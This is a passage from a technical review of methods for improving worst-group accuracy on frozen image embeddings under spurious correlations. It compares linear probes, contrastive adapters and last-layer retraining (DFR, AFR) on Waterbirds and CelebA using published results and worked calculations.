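Zero-shot accuracy of 51% on the worst group is still poor. The class embeddings reflect what the pretraining captions associated with each name, and pictures of waterbirds on the internet mostly show water. If the difference between the two class embeddings points partly towards water scenes, the background also shifts the zero-shot score. Zero-shot classification doesn't use the new training set, so that data can't worsen or correct the effect.

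### Can a linear classifier tell the bird from the background?

Training a linear probe better can help only if some linear classifier on the embeddings gets all four groups right. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) examined whether such a classifier exists for Waterbirds. They used three frozen encoders, none of them CLIP: a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a RegNetY pretrained on SWAG and then ImageNet, and DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained without labels.

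Their baseline was an unpenalised linear classifier trained on the whole embedding. To estimate what a linear classifier could achieve, they also trained on parts of the balanced test set and tested on the rest.

They then tried to separate the bird from the background with a linear autoencoder. One linear map splits the embedding into a part that predicts the class, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. A second linear map is trained to reconstruct the embedding from all three parts. An extra term in the loss penalises statistical dependence between the class part and the background part. They trained the autoencoder with group labels, repeating images from the rare groups until all groups were the same size. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

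| Features and training data | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Its 20 highest-variance directions | 51.3% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| Class part of the autoencoder | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| 20 highest-variance directions of the class part | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Whole embedding, trained on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

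Since the encoder is linear, a linear classifier on the class part is also a linear classifier on the original embedding. Ordinary training could therefore have found the ResNet-50 classifier with 81.7% worst-group accuracy, but it found one with 60.2%. Part of that gap may be due to the solver. Darbinyan and colleagues note that SGD, especially with early stopping, can find linear classifiers with higher worst-group accuracy, and Mehta and colleagues reached 69.7% with SGD on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

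Keeping only the 20 highest-variance directions lowered worst-group accuracy by eight or nine points for every encoder, but with ResNet-50, overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. This fits the idea that the background dominates those directions, although discarding the other directions must also have removed some information about the birds.

Darbinyan and colleagues ranked the coordinates by how much they responded to pixels of the bird rather than the background. Keeping the best 100 raised ResNet-50 to 67.7%, but the same approach gave no real gain for DINOv2, whose coordinates mix bird and background. A linear classifier can still ignore the background when the two are mixed, but it needs larger weights. If the change from landbird to waterbird and the change from land to water have a cosine similarity of 0.8, only 60% of the bird signal lies outside the background direction, and a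 classifier restricted to that part needs 2.8 times the squared weight norm.

Zaazou and Thomas also fitted a linear classifier to group-balanced data, using the same CLIP embeddings on which the ordinary probe reached 61.6%. This classifier reached 91.3% on the worst group, which is the most direct evidence that CLIP's embeddings allow a linear classifier to recognise the birds on either background.

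Zaazou and Thomas make the stronger claim that a scene's embedding is close to the sum of its object and background embeddings. They pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds to make 300,000 composites and measured the cosine similarity between each composite's embedding and the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. The averages were 0.79 to 0.82 for CLIP, 0.90 to 0.91 for SigLIP 2, and 0.63 to 0.75 for encoders trained without text.

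These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the embeddings of the two parts have a cosine similarity of c, a composite embedding identical to one part's embedding would still score √((1 + c)/2). For CLIP's ViT-B/16, that equals the measured 0.82 when c is only 0.34, but Zaazou and Thomas do not report c for images. They do report it for the same test on pairs of words, where c was 0.61 for the same model. An embedding of just one of the words would therefore score 0.90, the same as the score they measured. The score also doesn't track how well probes do. DINOv2 has some of the lowest scores (0.64 to 0.66), but the plain probe of Darbinyan and colleagues reached 88.5% on it.

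Other results from Zaazou and Thomas support a weaker version of the claim. In a two-dimensional map of CLIP embeddings, bird scenes cluster first by background and then by type of bird, as expected if the background accounts for most of the variance. When they averaged the embeddings of one object on up to 40 random backgrounds, the result moved closer to the object's text embedding and further from those of the backgrounds.

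They use these averages as targets for retraining the image encoder, so that an object gets the same embedding on any background. A linear probe on the retrained CLIP encoder reached 92.1% worst-group accuracy on the usual Waterbirds and 91.8% on the version without exceptions. But the Waterbirds result does not depend on the additive structure. Retraining with two random vectors as targets, one per class, still gave 90.2%, although worst-group accuracy on a set of natural animal photographs fell to 11.7%. The averaged targets preserve more of CLIP's ability to recognize objects, but not scenes: zero-shot accuracy on pictures of classrooms fell from 93% to zero.

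## Contrastive adapters on frozen embeddings

Adapters keep the encoder frozen and train only a small network between the image embedding and the class embeddings. Zhang and Ré found that ordinary adapter training can leave the worst group far below zero-shot accuracy. They proposed contrastive adapting, which trains the same network in a different way and did much better on Waterbirds and CelebA.

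### Ordinary adapters

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, designed the original version for tasks with 1 to 16 labelled images per class. Their adapter A has two linear layers, with a ReLU between them that replaces negative values with zero. The hidden layer is a quarter as wide as the embedding, which keeps the number of weights down. They then mix the output with the original embedding u:

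u* = α A(u) + (1 − α) u

When α is 0, this is zero-shot classification. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, with the class embeddings as fixed classifier weights. Gao and colleagues picked the best α for each dataset. With one training image per class on ImageNet, their adapter was 37 points more accurate than a linear probe, which has to learn its class weights from scratch. They aimed to raise average accuracy on 11 standard datasets, not accuracy on groups.

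Zhang and Ré leave out the mixing. They tried adding the input back to the output and saw no benefit. For an embedding of size D and a hidden layer of width H, their adapter is

f(u) = W₂ᵀ σ(W₁ᵀ u)

where σ is the ReLU, W₁ is a D × H matrix and W₂ is an H × D matrix.

Without the mixing, little ties the adapter to the zero-shot classifier. With two classes, whose normalised class embeddings are v₁ and v₀, the prediction depends only on the sign of

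f(u) · (v₁ − v₀) = a · σ(W₁ᵀ u), where a = W₂ (v₁ − v₀)

W₂ starts from random values and training can change it freely, so the vector a can take any value. The adapter is therefore a small neural-network classifier on the embeddings, and the class names barely constrain its decisions. Like a probe, it can learn the background from the training set.

With ResNet-50, the ordinary adapter's worst-group accuracy was 60.8% on Waterbirds and 36.1% on CelebA. Both figures are better than the linear probe's, but the CelebA figure is 38 points below zero-shot. Average accuracy on CelebA rose from 81.9% to 94.2%, so the average again did not show the worst group's decline. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA barely changed with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, at 36.7%.

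The Waterbirds result is more consistent across papers than the CelebA one. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports results for ordinary adapters on ResNet-50 embeddings, using a slightly different design that transforms the class embeddings as well as the image embeddings. Worst-group accuracy was 61.4% on Waterbirds, almost the same as the earlier result, but 60.6% on CelebA, 24 points higher than the earlier result. Average accuracy on CelebA differed by only 0.2 points.

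The zero-shot baselines also differ. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% for zero-shot ResNet-50 on CelebA, while Zhang and Ré report 74.0%. In the *Project-Probe-Aggregate* results, an ordinary adapter improves on zero-shot classification.

### Looking up training images instead

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tip-Adapter*, skip the training altogether. They store the embedding and the class of every training image and give each class c the score

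α Σ_i exp(−β (1 − s_i)) + s_c

where the sum runs over the stored images of class c. Here s_i is the cosine similarity between the test image and stored image i, and s_c is its similarity to the class embedding. The number α sets how much the stored images count relative to the zero-shot score, and β sets how quickly their influence falls with distance. On ImageNet, with 16 images per class, this raised accuracy from 60.3% to 62.0%. CLIP-Adapter reached 63.6%, but took 50 minutes to train. When Zhang and colleagues also trained the stored embeddings for five minutes, accuracy rose to 65.5%.

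Zhang and Ré tested classifying each image by its most similar training images, and intended this as a comparison with TIP-Adapter. But their description covers only the look-up and doesn't mention the zero-shot term s_c. The look-up scored 19.4% on the worst group of CelebA. It did better on datasets with no spurious attribute, scoring 64.0% on Living-17 and 51.5% on CIFAR-10.02.

The full formula might have done better on CelebA because it includes the zero-shot score, but the stored images would still reflect the group proportions. CelebA's training set has 48 non-blond men for every blond man, so a blond man's nearest neighbours may well be mostly non-blond. Storing the same number of images per class, as in the ImageNet test, balances the classes but not the groups within them.

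### The forerunner, Correct-n-Contrast

Contrastive adapting grew out of a method for training whole networks. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-n-Contrast*, noticed that worst-group accuracy tends to be low when a network embeds images of the same class but different groups far apart. Their alignment loss measures this as the average distance between the embeddings z of two groups g and g′ in the same class:

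L_align = (1 / (n_g n_g′)) Σ_i Σ_j ‖z_i − z_j‖

Here i runs over the n_g images of one group and j over the n_g′ images of the other. They also prove that, for each class, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B C₁ L_align + C₂ √(8 log(k/δ) / n)

B limits the size of the last layer's weights, C₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the network's output, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. The class has k groups, and the smallest has n training images. L_align is the largest alignment loss between any two of these groups.

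For waterbirds, n is 56 and k is 2, so with δ at 0.05 the last term is 0.73 C₂. The gap can never exceed C₂, so even perfect alignment would guarantee very little. For the 1,387 blond men in CelebA, the term falls to 0.15 C₂. The theorem is a reason to try bringing groups together, but evidence that the method works has to come from experiments.

The method first trains a network by ERM and records its predictions, which often follow the spurious attribute. It then trains a second network to bring each image closer to images of its own class that got a different prediction, and to move it away from images of other classes that got the same prediction. For example, if the first network labels a waterbird on land as a landbird, the second learns to place it near correctly labelled waterbirds and away from landbirds on land. A cross-entropy loss trains the classifier at the same time.

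Without group labels in training, this method reached 88.5% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 88.8% on the worst group of CelebA. Group DRO, which needs group labels to minimise the worst group's loss, reached 89.9% and 88.9%.

The choice of pairs matters more than the contrastive loss itself. When *Correct-n-Contrast* chooses pairs by class alone, without using the first network's predictions, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 62.3%, close to the 62.6% from ERM.

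Choosing good pairs depends on inferring the groups accurately. The first network's predictions matched the spurious attribute 94.7% of the time on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure is less informative than it looks, because a perfect bird classifier's predictions would also match the background on 95.0% of the training images. In a test with coloured digits, the method's worst-group accuracy was 80.6% with the true colour labels and 61.3% when 10% of those labels were replaced at random.

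### How contrastive adapting works

Zhang and Ré apply the same idea to frozen embeddings, which removes the need to train a large network even once. The procedure has six steps:

1. Embed the training images and the class names, and make an initial prediction for each image.
2. Use every image with a wrong initial prediction as an anchor.
3. For each anchor, draw positives at random from the images of its class with correct initial predictions.
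4. Find the images of other classes whose original embeddings are most similar to the anchor, and draw negatives from among them.
5. Update the adapter with a contrastive loss, which rewards it for placing the anchor closer to the positives than to the negatives.
6. Within each class, repeat the wrongly predicted images until they are as numerous as the correctly predicted ones, and update the adapter with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on a batch of this resampled data.

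The last two steps alternate throughout training. For an anchor u with P positives p and a set of negatives m, the contrastive loss is

ℓ(u) = −(1/P) Σ_p log [ exp(s_p/τ) / (exp(s_p/τ) + Σ_m exp(s_m/τ)) ]

where s_p and s_m are the cosine similarities between the adapter's output for the anchor and its outputs for the positive and the negatives. Zhang and Ré set the temperature τ to 0.1.

Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on land, with one waterbird on water as the positive and one landbird on land as the negative. The adapter starts with a similarity of 0.6 to the positive and 0.8 to the negative, because the anchor and the negative share a background. Dividing by 0.1 gives 6 and 8, so the fraction is

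e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁸) = 403 / (403 + 2,981) = 0.119

and the loss is −log 0.119 = 2.13. If training raises the similarity to the positive to 0.9 and lowers the similarity to the negative to 0.5, the fraction becomes 0.982 and the loss 0.018.

With a single negative, only the difference between the two similarities matters. At a temperature of 0.1, a difference of 0.2 brings the fraction to 88%. The cross-entropy loss uses CLIP's temperature of 0.01, so a difference of 0.02 between the similarities to two class embeddings gives the same probability. The contrastive loss therefore still has a sizeable gradient at differences where the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat. More negatives strengthen this effect. With 2,048 negatives all equally similar to the anchor, a positive has to be 0.76 more similar for the fraction to reach one half.

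For both Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré list 2,048 positives and 2,048 negatives per anchor, with the negatives drawn from the 4,096 nearest images of other classes. The Waterbirds training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so this pool includes every image of the other class, and step 4 does not select hard cases with these settings. It does select them on CelebA, which has about 24,000 images of blond people and 139,000 of others.

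With only one positive and one negative per anchor, the method still improved substantially on zero-shot classification on both datasets, and using more helped only slightly.

### Where the initial predictions come from

The initial predictions are zero-shot by default, but for Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhang and Ré got them by clustering the embeddings. They first reduced the number of dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together, and then used K-means to divide the embeddings into as many clusters as there are classes. They tried both zero-shot and clustering-based predictions on each dataset and kept whichever gave the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data.

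This choice probably matters a lot on CelebA. Zero-shot ResNet-50 already classifies most blond men correctly, so using its predictions would make most of them positives and few of them anchors. If the clusters follow gender instead, blond men count as wrongly predicted and become anchors, with blond women as their positives, which is the pairing the method depends on.

If the clusters on Waterbirds followed the background exactly, the anchors would be the 240 images with mismatched backgrounds. Step 6 would then repeat each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 19 times to match the 1,057 waterbirds on water. The clusters may well follow the background closely, since Zaazou and Thomas found that bird scenes in CLIP's embedding space cluster first by background.

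*Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports that contrastive adapting infers minority groups with lower precision and recall than the paper's own method does on both datasets. But it describes contrastive adapting as using zero-shot predictions, so the comparison may not apply to the clusters that Zhang and Ré used.

Training with clusters or zero-shot predictions requires no group labels, but choosing between them required group labels, as did choosing the learning rate, weight decay, number of positives and negatives, and stopping point. Someone without group labels on the validation set would have to guess which kind of initial prediction suits the data.

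### Results with and without a spurious attribute

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets for the adapters.

| Encoder | Dataset | Zero-shot | Ordinary adapter | Contrastive adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 36.6% | 60.8% (96.0%) | 83.7% (89.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 74.0% | 36.1% (94.2%) | 90.0% (90.7%) |
| ResNet-50 | Living-17 | 6.0% | 70.7% (94.0%) | 62.0% (90.9%) |
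| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10.02 | 39.1% | 68.8% (86.0%) | 60.7% (80.9%) |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 25.7% | 78.4% (97.8%) | 86.9% (96.2%) |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 62.1% | 36.7% (94.2%) | 84.6% (90.4%) |
| ViT-L/14 | Living-17 | 4.0% | 82.8% (98.2%) | 80.0% (97.5%) |
| ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-10.02 | 72.0% | 87.0% (96.9%) | 82.2% (96.1%) |

Contrastive adapters beat zero-shot classification in all eight rows. They also beat ordinary adapters by 8 to 54 points on Waterbirds and CelebA, but did worse than them on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02. With ResNet-50, ordinary adapters also did better on the three other image datasets, scoring 61.3% against 55.3% for contrastive adapters on Nonliving-26, 68.2% against 59.7% on CIFAR-10.001, and 41.3% against 39.2% on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS.

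Zhang and Ré attribute this to group balance, since ordinary adapters did better on balanced data. That fits Living-17 but not CIFAR-10.02, whose groups are very uneven. As with linear probes, the datasets divide more cleanly by whether they have a spurious attribute. In datasets without one, a wrong initial prediction may just mean that an image is difficult, and repeating such images distorts the training data without correcting a misleading correlation.

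Contrastive adapters also improve other encoders on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 33.6% to 82.0% with CLIP's ResNet-101, from 47.0% to 80.7% with ViT-B/32 and from 34.0% to 83.1% with ViT-B/16. With two versions of CLOOB, a related image-text model, the adapters reached 83.0% and 85.8%. The results are much closer together than the zero-shot baselines. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports 57% to 67% for plain linear probes on the same three CLIP encoders, so part of the improvement does not require contrastive training.

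Contrastive adapters often lower average accuracy while improving accuracy on the worst group. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, the contrastive adapter's average accuracy was 6.6 points lower than an ordinary adapter's and 2.8 points lower than zero-shot. Out of 1,000 new images with the group proportions of the training data, the contrastive adapter would misclassify 106 and the ordinary one 40. About 12 of the 1,000 would be waterbirds on land, and if these are the worst group for both adapters, the contrastive one would get about three more of them right. With ViT-L/14 the gap in total errors is smaller, at 16 extra errors per 1,000 images.

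An extreme case is CivilComments-WILDS, a text dataset where the task is to spot toxic comments. With embeddings from the language model GPT-Neo, contrastive adapting raised worst-group accuracy from 16.0% to 50.1%, but average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 54.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

No adapter can recover information that the encoder has discarded, because images with identical embeddings always get the same output. Zhang and Ré warn that the encoder could discard needed information when a task differs a lot from the pretraining data, and that it may then need fine-tuning. The satellite images may be an example, since even the best method they tried on those embeddings, the ordinary adapter, had an average accuracy of only 43.6%.

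### The loss and the sampling

Contrastive adapting changes both the loss and the choice of training images. Zhang and Ré tested each change separately on ResNet-50 embeddings, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8% | 36.1% | 70.7% | 68.8% |
| Sampling by initial predictions only | 56.3% | 84.5% | 58.7% | 58.5% |
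| Contrastive loss only | 75.2% | 51.4% | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Both | 83.7% | 90.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% |

On CelebA, most of the improvement comes from the sampling. Repeating the wrongly predicted images raised worst-group accuracy by 48 points, and the contrastive loss added 5.5 more. The 5.5-point gain is weak evidence that the loss helps, because the result with sampling alone had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across seeds and the test set has few blond men. DFR, which refits a linear classifier after balancing the inferred groups, also reached 89.6% on these embeddings without a contrastive loss.

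The evidence for the contrastive loss is much stronger on Waterbirds. Sampling alone lowered worst-group accuracy, and adding the contrastive loss raised it by 27 points. The pattern held across five CLIP encoders, with the loss adding at least about 12 points and 18 on average. DFR reached at most 63.9% worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50.

The cross-entropy loss is just as necessary. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 23.1% to 82.4% across the five encoders, and for two of them the standard deviation between seeds was 10 points or more. The contrastive loss depends only on the similarities between images, so rotating all the adapter's outputs together leaves it unchanged, even though the rotation can move every waterbird closer to the embedding of "landbird". The cross-entropy loss fixes the outputs in relation to the class embeddings.

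### Cost and small training sets

For ResNet-50 embeddings of size 1,024 and a hidden layer of width 128, the adapter's two weight matrices have 2 × 1,024 × 128 = 262,144 entries. Zhang and Ré report 263,424 trainable parameters. The other 1,280 match the output layer's 1,024 offsets plus 256 parameters for batch normalisation, a rescaling of the hidden values that they found helpful. The same calculation for ViT-L/14, with embeddings of size 768, gives the 197,632 parameters they report.

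The reported percentages for these counts, 1.03% and 0.77%, are relative to the 25.6 million parameters of a standard ResNet-50. This is a fair comparison with earlier methods, which retrain a whole ResNet-50. The ViT-L/14 image encoder is much larger, with about 300 million parameters, and the adapter has less than 0.1% as many.

Training a contrastive adapter for 100 epochs on the Waterbirds embeddings from ResNet-50 took about 30 minutes on one Nvidia P100, a GPU released in 2016. The encoder has to process each training image only once, before adapter training starts. At test time, the encoder accounts for nearly all the computation. In the Tip-Adapter experiments, adding CLIP-Adapter's similar network raised inference time from 10.2 to 10.6 milliseconds.

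A small network on good embeddings should also need fewer training images. Zhang and Ré tested this on reduced versions of Waterbirds with the original group proportions. With 100 images, only one of them from the smallest group, the contrastive adapter's worst-group accuracy was still 20.8 points above zero-shot. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which uses a few group labels to infer the rest and trains a whole ResNet-50, was 42.6 points below the adapter on the worst group with 100 images and 25.9 points below with 250.

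Zhang and Ré also put SSA 17.6 points below zero-shot with 100 images, which would make the gap between the two methods 38.4 points instead of 42.6, so one of the published differences must be slightly off. The comparison also mixes the effect of the small adapter with that of CLIP's pretraining, since the SSA network was pretrained only on ImageNet. Someone with 100 training images might also struggle to find enough group-labelled validation images to tune the adapter.

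The older approach of training a whole network is still competitive when the full training sets are used. One such method, Correct-n-Contrast, was almost five points ahead of the ResNet-50 contrastive adapter on Waterbirds and about one point behind on CelebA, a gap well within the margin of error for blond men.

### Results from other researchers

The independent evidence is mixed. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* lists contrastive adapters at 83.7% and 90.0% with ResNet-50 and at 86.9% and 84.6% with ViT-L/14. These numbers and their accompanying averages match the original results exactly, so they were presumably copied rather than replicated.

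A later comparison of methods for CLIP did rerun contrastive adapters, with lower results in most cases:

| Encoder | Dataset | Original worst group | Rerun worst group | Rerun average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 83.7% | 69.9% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 90.0% | 64.0% | 90.2% |
| Vision Transformer | Waterbirds | 86.9% | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Vision Transformer | CelebA | 84.6% | 76.1% | 93.1% |

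Only the Waterbirds rerun with a Vision Transformer nearly matched the original result. The 26-point drop on CelebA with ResNet-50 is far too large to be explained by the small number of blond men. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, average accuracy was barely higher than worst-group accuracy, so the adapter did poorly on the common groups too. Different settings or initial predictions could explain much of this. Using zero-shot predictions instead of clusters as the starting point would be especially likely to hurt accuracy on CelebA. Still, all four reruns beat the ERM baseline in the same comparison, by 11 to 53 points.

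Contrastive adapters can do worse than zero-shot classification, although they improved on it in all of Zhang and Ré's tests. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports results on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 77.9% for contrastive adapters and 86.2% for zero-shot classification. With ViT-L/14, it was 91.3% and 93.2%. MetaShift has a spurious attribute, the kind of problem on which contrastive adapters did best in the original experiments, but its zero-shot accuracy is already high. Training a contrastive adapter on such data could lower worst-group accuracy, and detecting the drop would require group labels.

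## Last-layer retraining on group-balanced data

If every group in the training data has the same size, the background no longer predicts the class, so relying on it does not help a probe. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses this idea in deep feature reweighting (DFR), which keeps a trained network's features and replaces only the linear classifier on top of them.

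### How DFR works

DFR starts from a network that has already trained on the skewed data by ERM, and it needs a set of images with group labels. It has four steps:

1. Run the labelled images through the frozen network and store their features.
2. Draw the same number of images at random from each group, as many as the smallest group has.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the drawn features, with a penalty on large weights.
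4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new draws, and average the resulting weights.

The images for retraining normally come from held-out data, because a network that fits its training images perfectly may have memorised the rare ones. Their features can then look well separated even if those of new images from the same groups would not be. Frozen CLIP embeddings avoid this problem because CLIP's encoder has never trained on the task's labels, so the ordinary training set can be used if it has group labels.

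The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so each group-balanced draw has 4 × 56 = 224 images, or 4.7% of the set. Each draw includes only 1.6% of the landbirds on land. Averaging over several draws uses more of these landbirds, but every draw contains the same 56 waterbirds on land, so averaging can't reduce the error that comes from having so few of them.

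A draw of 224 images is also much smaller than the number of embedding dimensions (768 or 1,024), so a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly. The penalty in step 3 then largely determines which of the many perfectly fitting classifiers training produces.

The alternative to subsampling is upsampling, which repeats images from the smaller groups until each group has 3,498. Each waterbird on land then appears about 62 times and each landbird on water 19 times. No image goes to waste. One can compare the two approaches by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give an average with the same sampling error. With weights w_i and group sizes n_g, and the same total weight for each group, it is

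(Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i² = 16 / Σ_g (1/n_g) = 16 / (1/56 + 1/184 + 1/1,057 + 1/3,498) ≈ 652

This is almost three times the 224 from subsampling, but all the extra information concerns the three larger groups. The training set still has only 56 different waterbirds on land, and memorising one of them now lowers the loss as much as correctly classifying 62 landbirds on land. Repeating images also doesn't change the maximum-margin classifier, although discarding them can.

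The source of the group-labelled images can matter more than this choice. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists the group sizes of the validation sets, which give the following balanced draws.

| Source of images | Smallest group | Balanced draw |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, training set | 56 | 224 |
| Waterbirds, one fifth of the training set | about 11 | about 44 |
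| Waterbirds, validation set | 133 | 532 |
| CelebA, training set | 1,387 | 5,548 |
| CelebA, validation set | 182 | 728 |

The Waterbirds validation set is a quarter the size of the training set but yields a group-balanced subset more than twice as large, because its backgrounds are evenly split. DFR results that use this validation set are therefore better than someone with only skewed data could expect.

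### True and inferred groups

The original version of DFR needs a true group label for every image in the set it samples from. Zhang and Ré assumed that the training data had no group labels, so they tested a different version on CLIP. They made an initial prediction for each training image and treated the correctly and wrongly predicted images as separate groups. The main text describes these as zero-shot predictions, but according to the preprint's appendix, Zhang and Ré used the same clusters for DFR on Waterbirds and CelebA as for their contrastive adapters. Papers call both versions DFR, although they need different labels.

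Inferring the groups makes the balance much less exact, even when most of the predictions are right. Suppose a model correctly predicts the background for 95% of the images in every group of the Waterbirds training set. It labels about 106 of the 1,113 waterbirds as on land: 53 of the 56 that really are on land, and 53 of the 1,057 that are on water. A sample balanced by these labels takes half its waterbirds from the 106 and half from the rest, so only about a quarter of its waterbirds are really on land. The same happens with landbirds, so the background matches the class in about three quarters of the sample. That is much lower than the 95% in the original training set, but a probe can still use the background to predict the class.

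The table shows worst-group accuracy with inferred groups, with average accuracy in brackets for DFR.

| Encoder | Dataset | Ordinary probe | DFR, subsampled | DFR, upsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 7.9% | 63.9% (91.8%) | 51.3% (92.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 11.9% | 76.9% (92.5%) | 89.6% (91.8%) |
| ResNet-50 | Living-17 | 53.3% | 46.7% (89.4%) | 44.0% (86.4%) |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10.02 | 51.3% | 45.0% (75.0%) | 38.5% (77.9%) |
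| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 65.9% | 51.9% (95.7%) | 65.9% (96.1%) |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 28.3% | 76.3% (92.1%) | 83.7% (91.2%) |
| ViT-L/14 | Living-17 | 84.0% | 84.0% (98.5%) | 78.7% (97.3%) |
| ViT-L/14 | CIFAR-10.02 | 87.5% | 85.5% (96.6%) | 72.5% (93.8%) |

On CelebA, DFR beat the ordinary probe by 48 to 78 points and lowered average accuracy by at most 3.5 points. It also beat zero-shot classification, although the subsampled version's lead of 2.9 points with ResNet-50 is within the margin of error for a group of 180 blond men.

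The Waterbirds results are weaker. With ResNet-50, DFR reversed the ordinary probe's collapse in worst-group accuracy, but the upsampled version reached only 51.3%, below the 55.9% from zero-shot classification with prompts that mention the background. With ViT-L/14, DFR did not improve worst-group accuracy over the ordinary probe, and subsampling lowered it by 14 points. On Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, which have no spurious attribute, DFR never beat the ordinary probe, just as contrastive adapters never beat ordinary adapters.

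Neither subsampling nor upsampling is consistently better. On Waterbirds, subsampling scored 13 points higher than upsampling with ResNet-50 but 14 points lower with ViT-L/14. On CelebA, upsampling scored higher with both encoders, even though a balanced subsample of CelebA has thousands of images.

The training recipe may be part of the reason. Zhang and Ré report training all their probes with SGD for a limited number of epochs, so a smaller training set also means fewer updates. At their batch size of 128, 100 epochs on 224 images would be 200 updates, compared with about 11,000 on the upsampled data. A solver that runs until the loss stops falling would avoid this.

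Zhang and Ré did not test DFR with true group labels. In the closest comparison on CLIP embeddings, Zaazou and Thomas fitted a classifier to group-balanced Waterbirds data and reached 91.3% on the worst group, 25 points above the best DFR result in the table. Only part of that gap comes from inferring groups, because the encoder and the training procedure also differed. Contrastive adapters started from the same clusters as DFR and reached 83.7% with ResNet-50, so the clusters contained more useful information than DFR used.

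### Variants that need fewer group labels

Class balancing is the substitute for group balancing that needs the least annotation, since it uses only class labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) tested it in *Towards Last-Layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*. In CelebA, giving both classes half the total weight raises blond men's share of that weight from 0.9% to 2.9%, because they belong to the rarer class. In Waterbirds, it raises the share for waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% but lowers the share for landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%. Within each class, 95% of the birds still have the matching background.

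Balancing the classes by discarding images leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Hill and colleagues found that this kind of subsampling harmed the worst group on Waterbirds.

LaBonte and colleagues also proposed finding rare groups by comparing the predictions of two models, such as the final network and a more strongly regularised version of it. They then retrain the last layer on the held-out images where the predictions differ. If one model relies more on the background than the other, the models should mostly agree on images where bird and background match and disagree where they conflict. Rare groups would then make up a much larger share of the selected images than of the whole held-out set.

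Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), keeps all the held-out images but gives them different weights. As Hill and colleagues set it out, the weight of image i is

ω_i = β_i exp(−γ p_i) / Σ_j β_j exp(−γ p_j)

Here p_i is the probability the first classifier gives the correct class, β_i is one divided by the number of held-out images in that class, and γ is a tuning parameter. At γ = 0, the formula only balances the classes. Larger values give more weight to images the first classifier gets wrong.

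Suppose that classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for every waterbird on water and 0.10 for every waterbird on land. Each waterbird on land then has exp(0.85γ) times the weight of one on water. In a held-out set with the usual proportions, waterbirds on land account for 5% of the total weight of their class at γ = 0 and 51% at γ = 3.5. At γ = 10 they account for more than 99%, so waterbirds on water have almost no effect on the new classifier. Choosing a γ that works well for the worst group therefore normally requires some validation images with group labels.

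AFR works best when the first classifier fails clearly on the rare groups. The ordinary ResNet-50 probe would be a good starting point because it gets only 7.9% of Waterbirds' worst group right. The ViT-L/14 probe gets 65.9% right, and those images would gain little weight. This is not necessarily a problem for them, but the reweighted set would be less balanced than the one in the example.

### Why retraining can help without balanced data

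LaBonte and colleagues reported that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out images were a random part of the skewed training set. They called this a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data or group labels. Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, later looked for an explanation and concluded that there was little free improvement.

Their first hypothesis was based on neural collapse, the tendency of a network's features to converge to a single point per class late in training. If the common groups determine where that point lies, the original classifier would be biased towards them. The features of held-out examples do not collapse in the same way, so gradient descent on them might find a fairer maximum-margin classifier.

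The experiments did not support this. Hill and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on two text datasets, for more than three times the usual number of steps. The spread of features within each class never approached zero relative to the distance between classes. After ten times the usual number of retraining steps, the new last layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin classifier. A group's smallest margin in the held-out set also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

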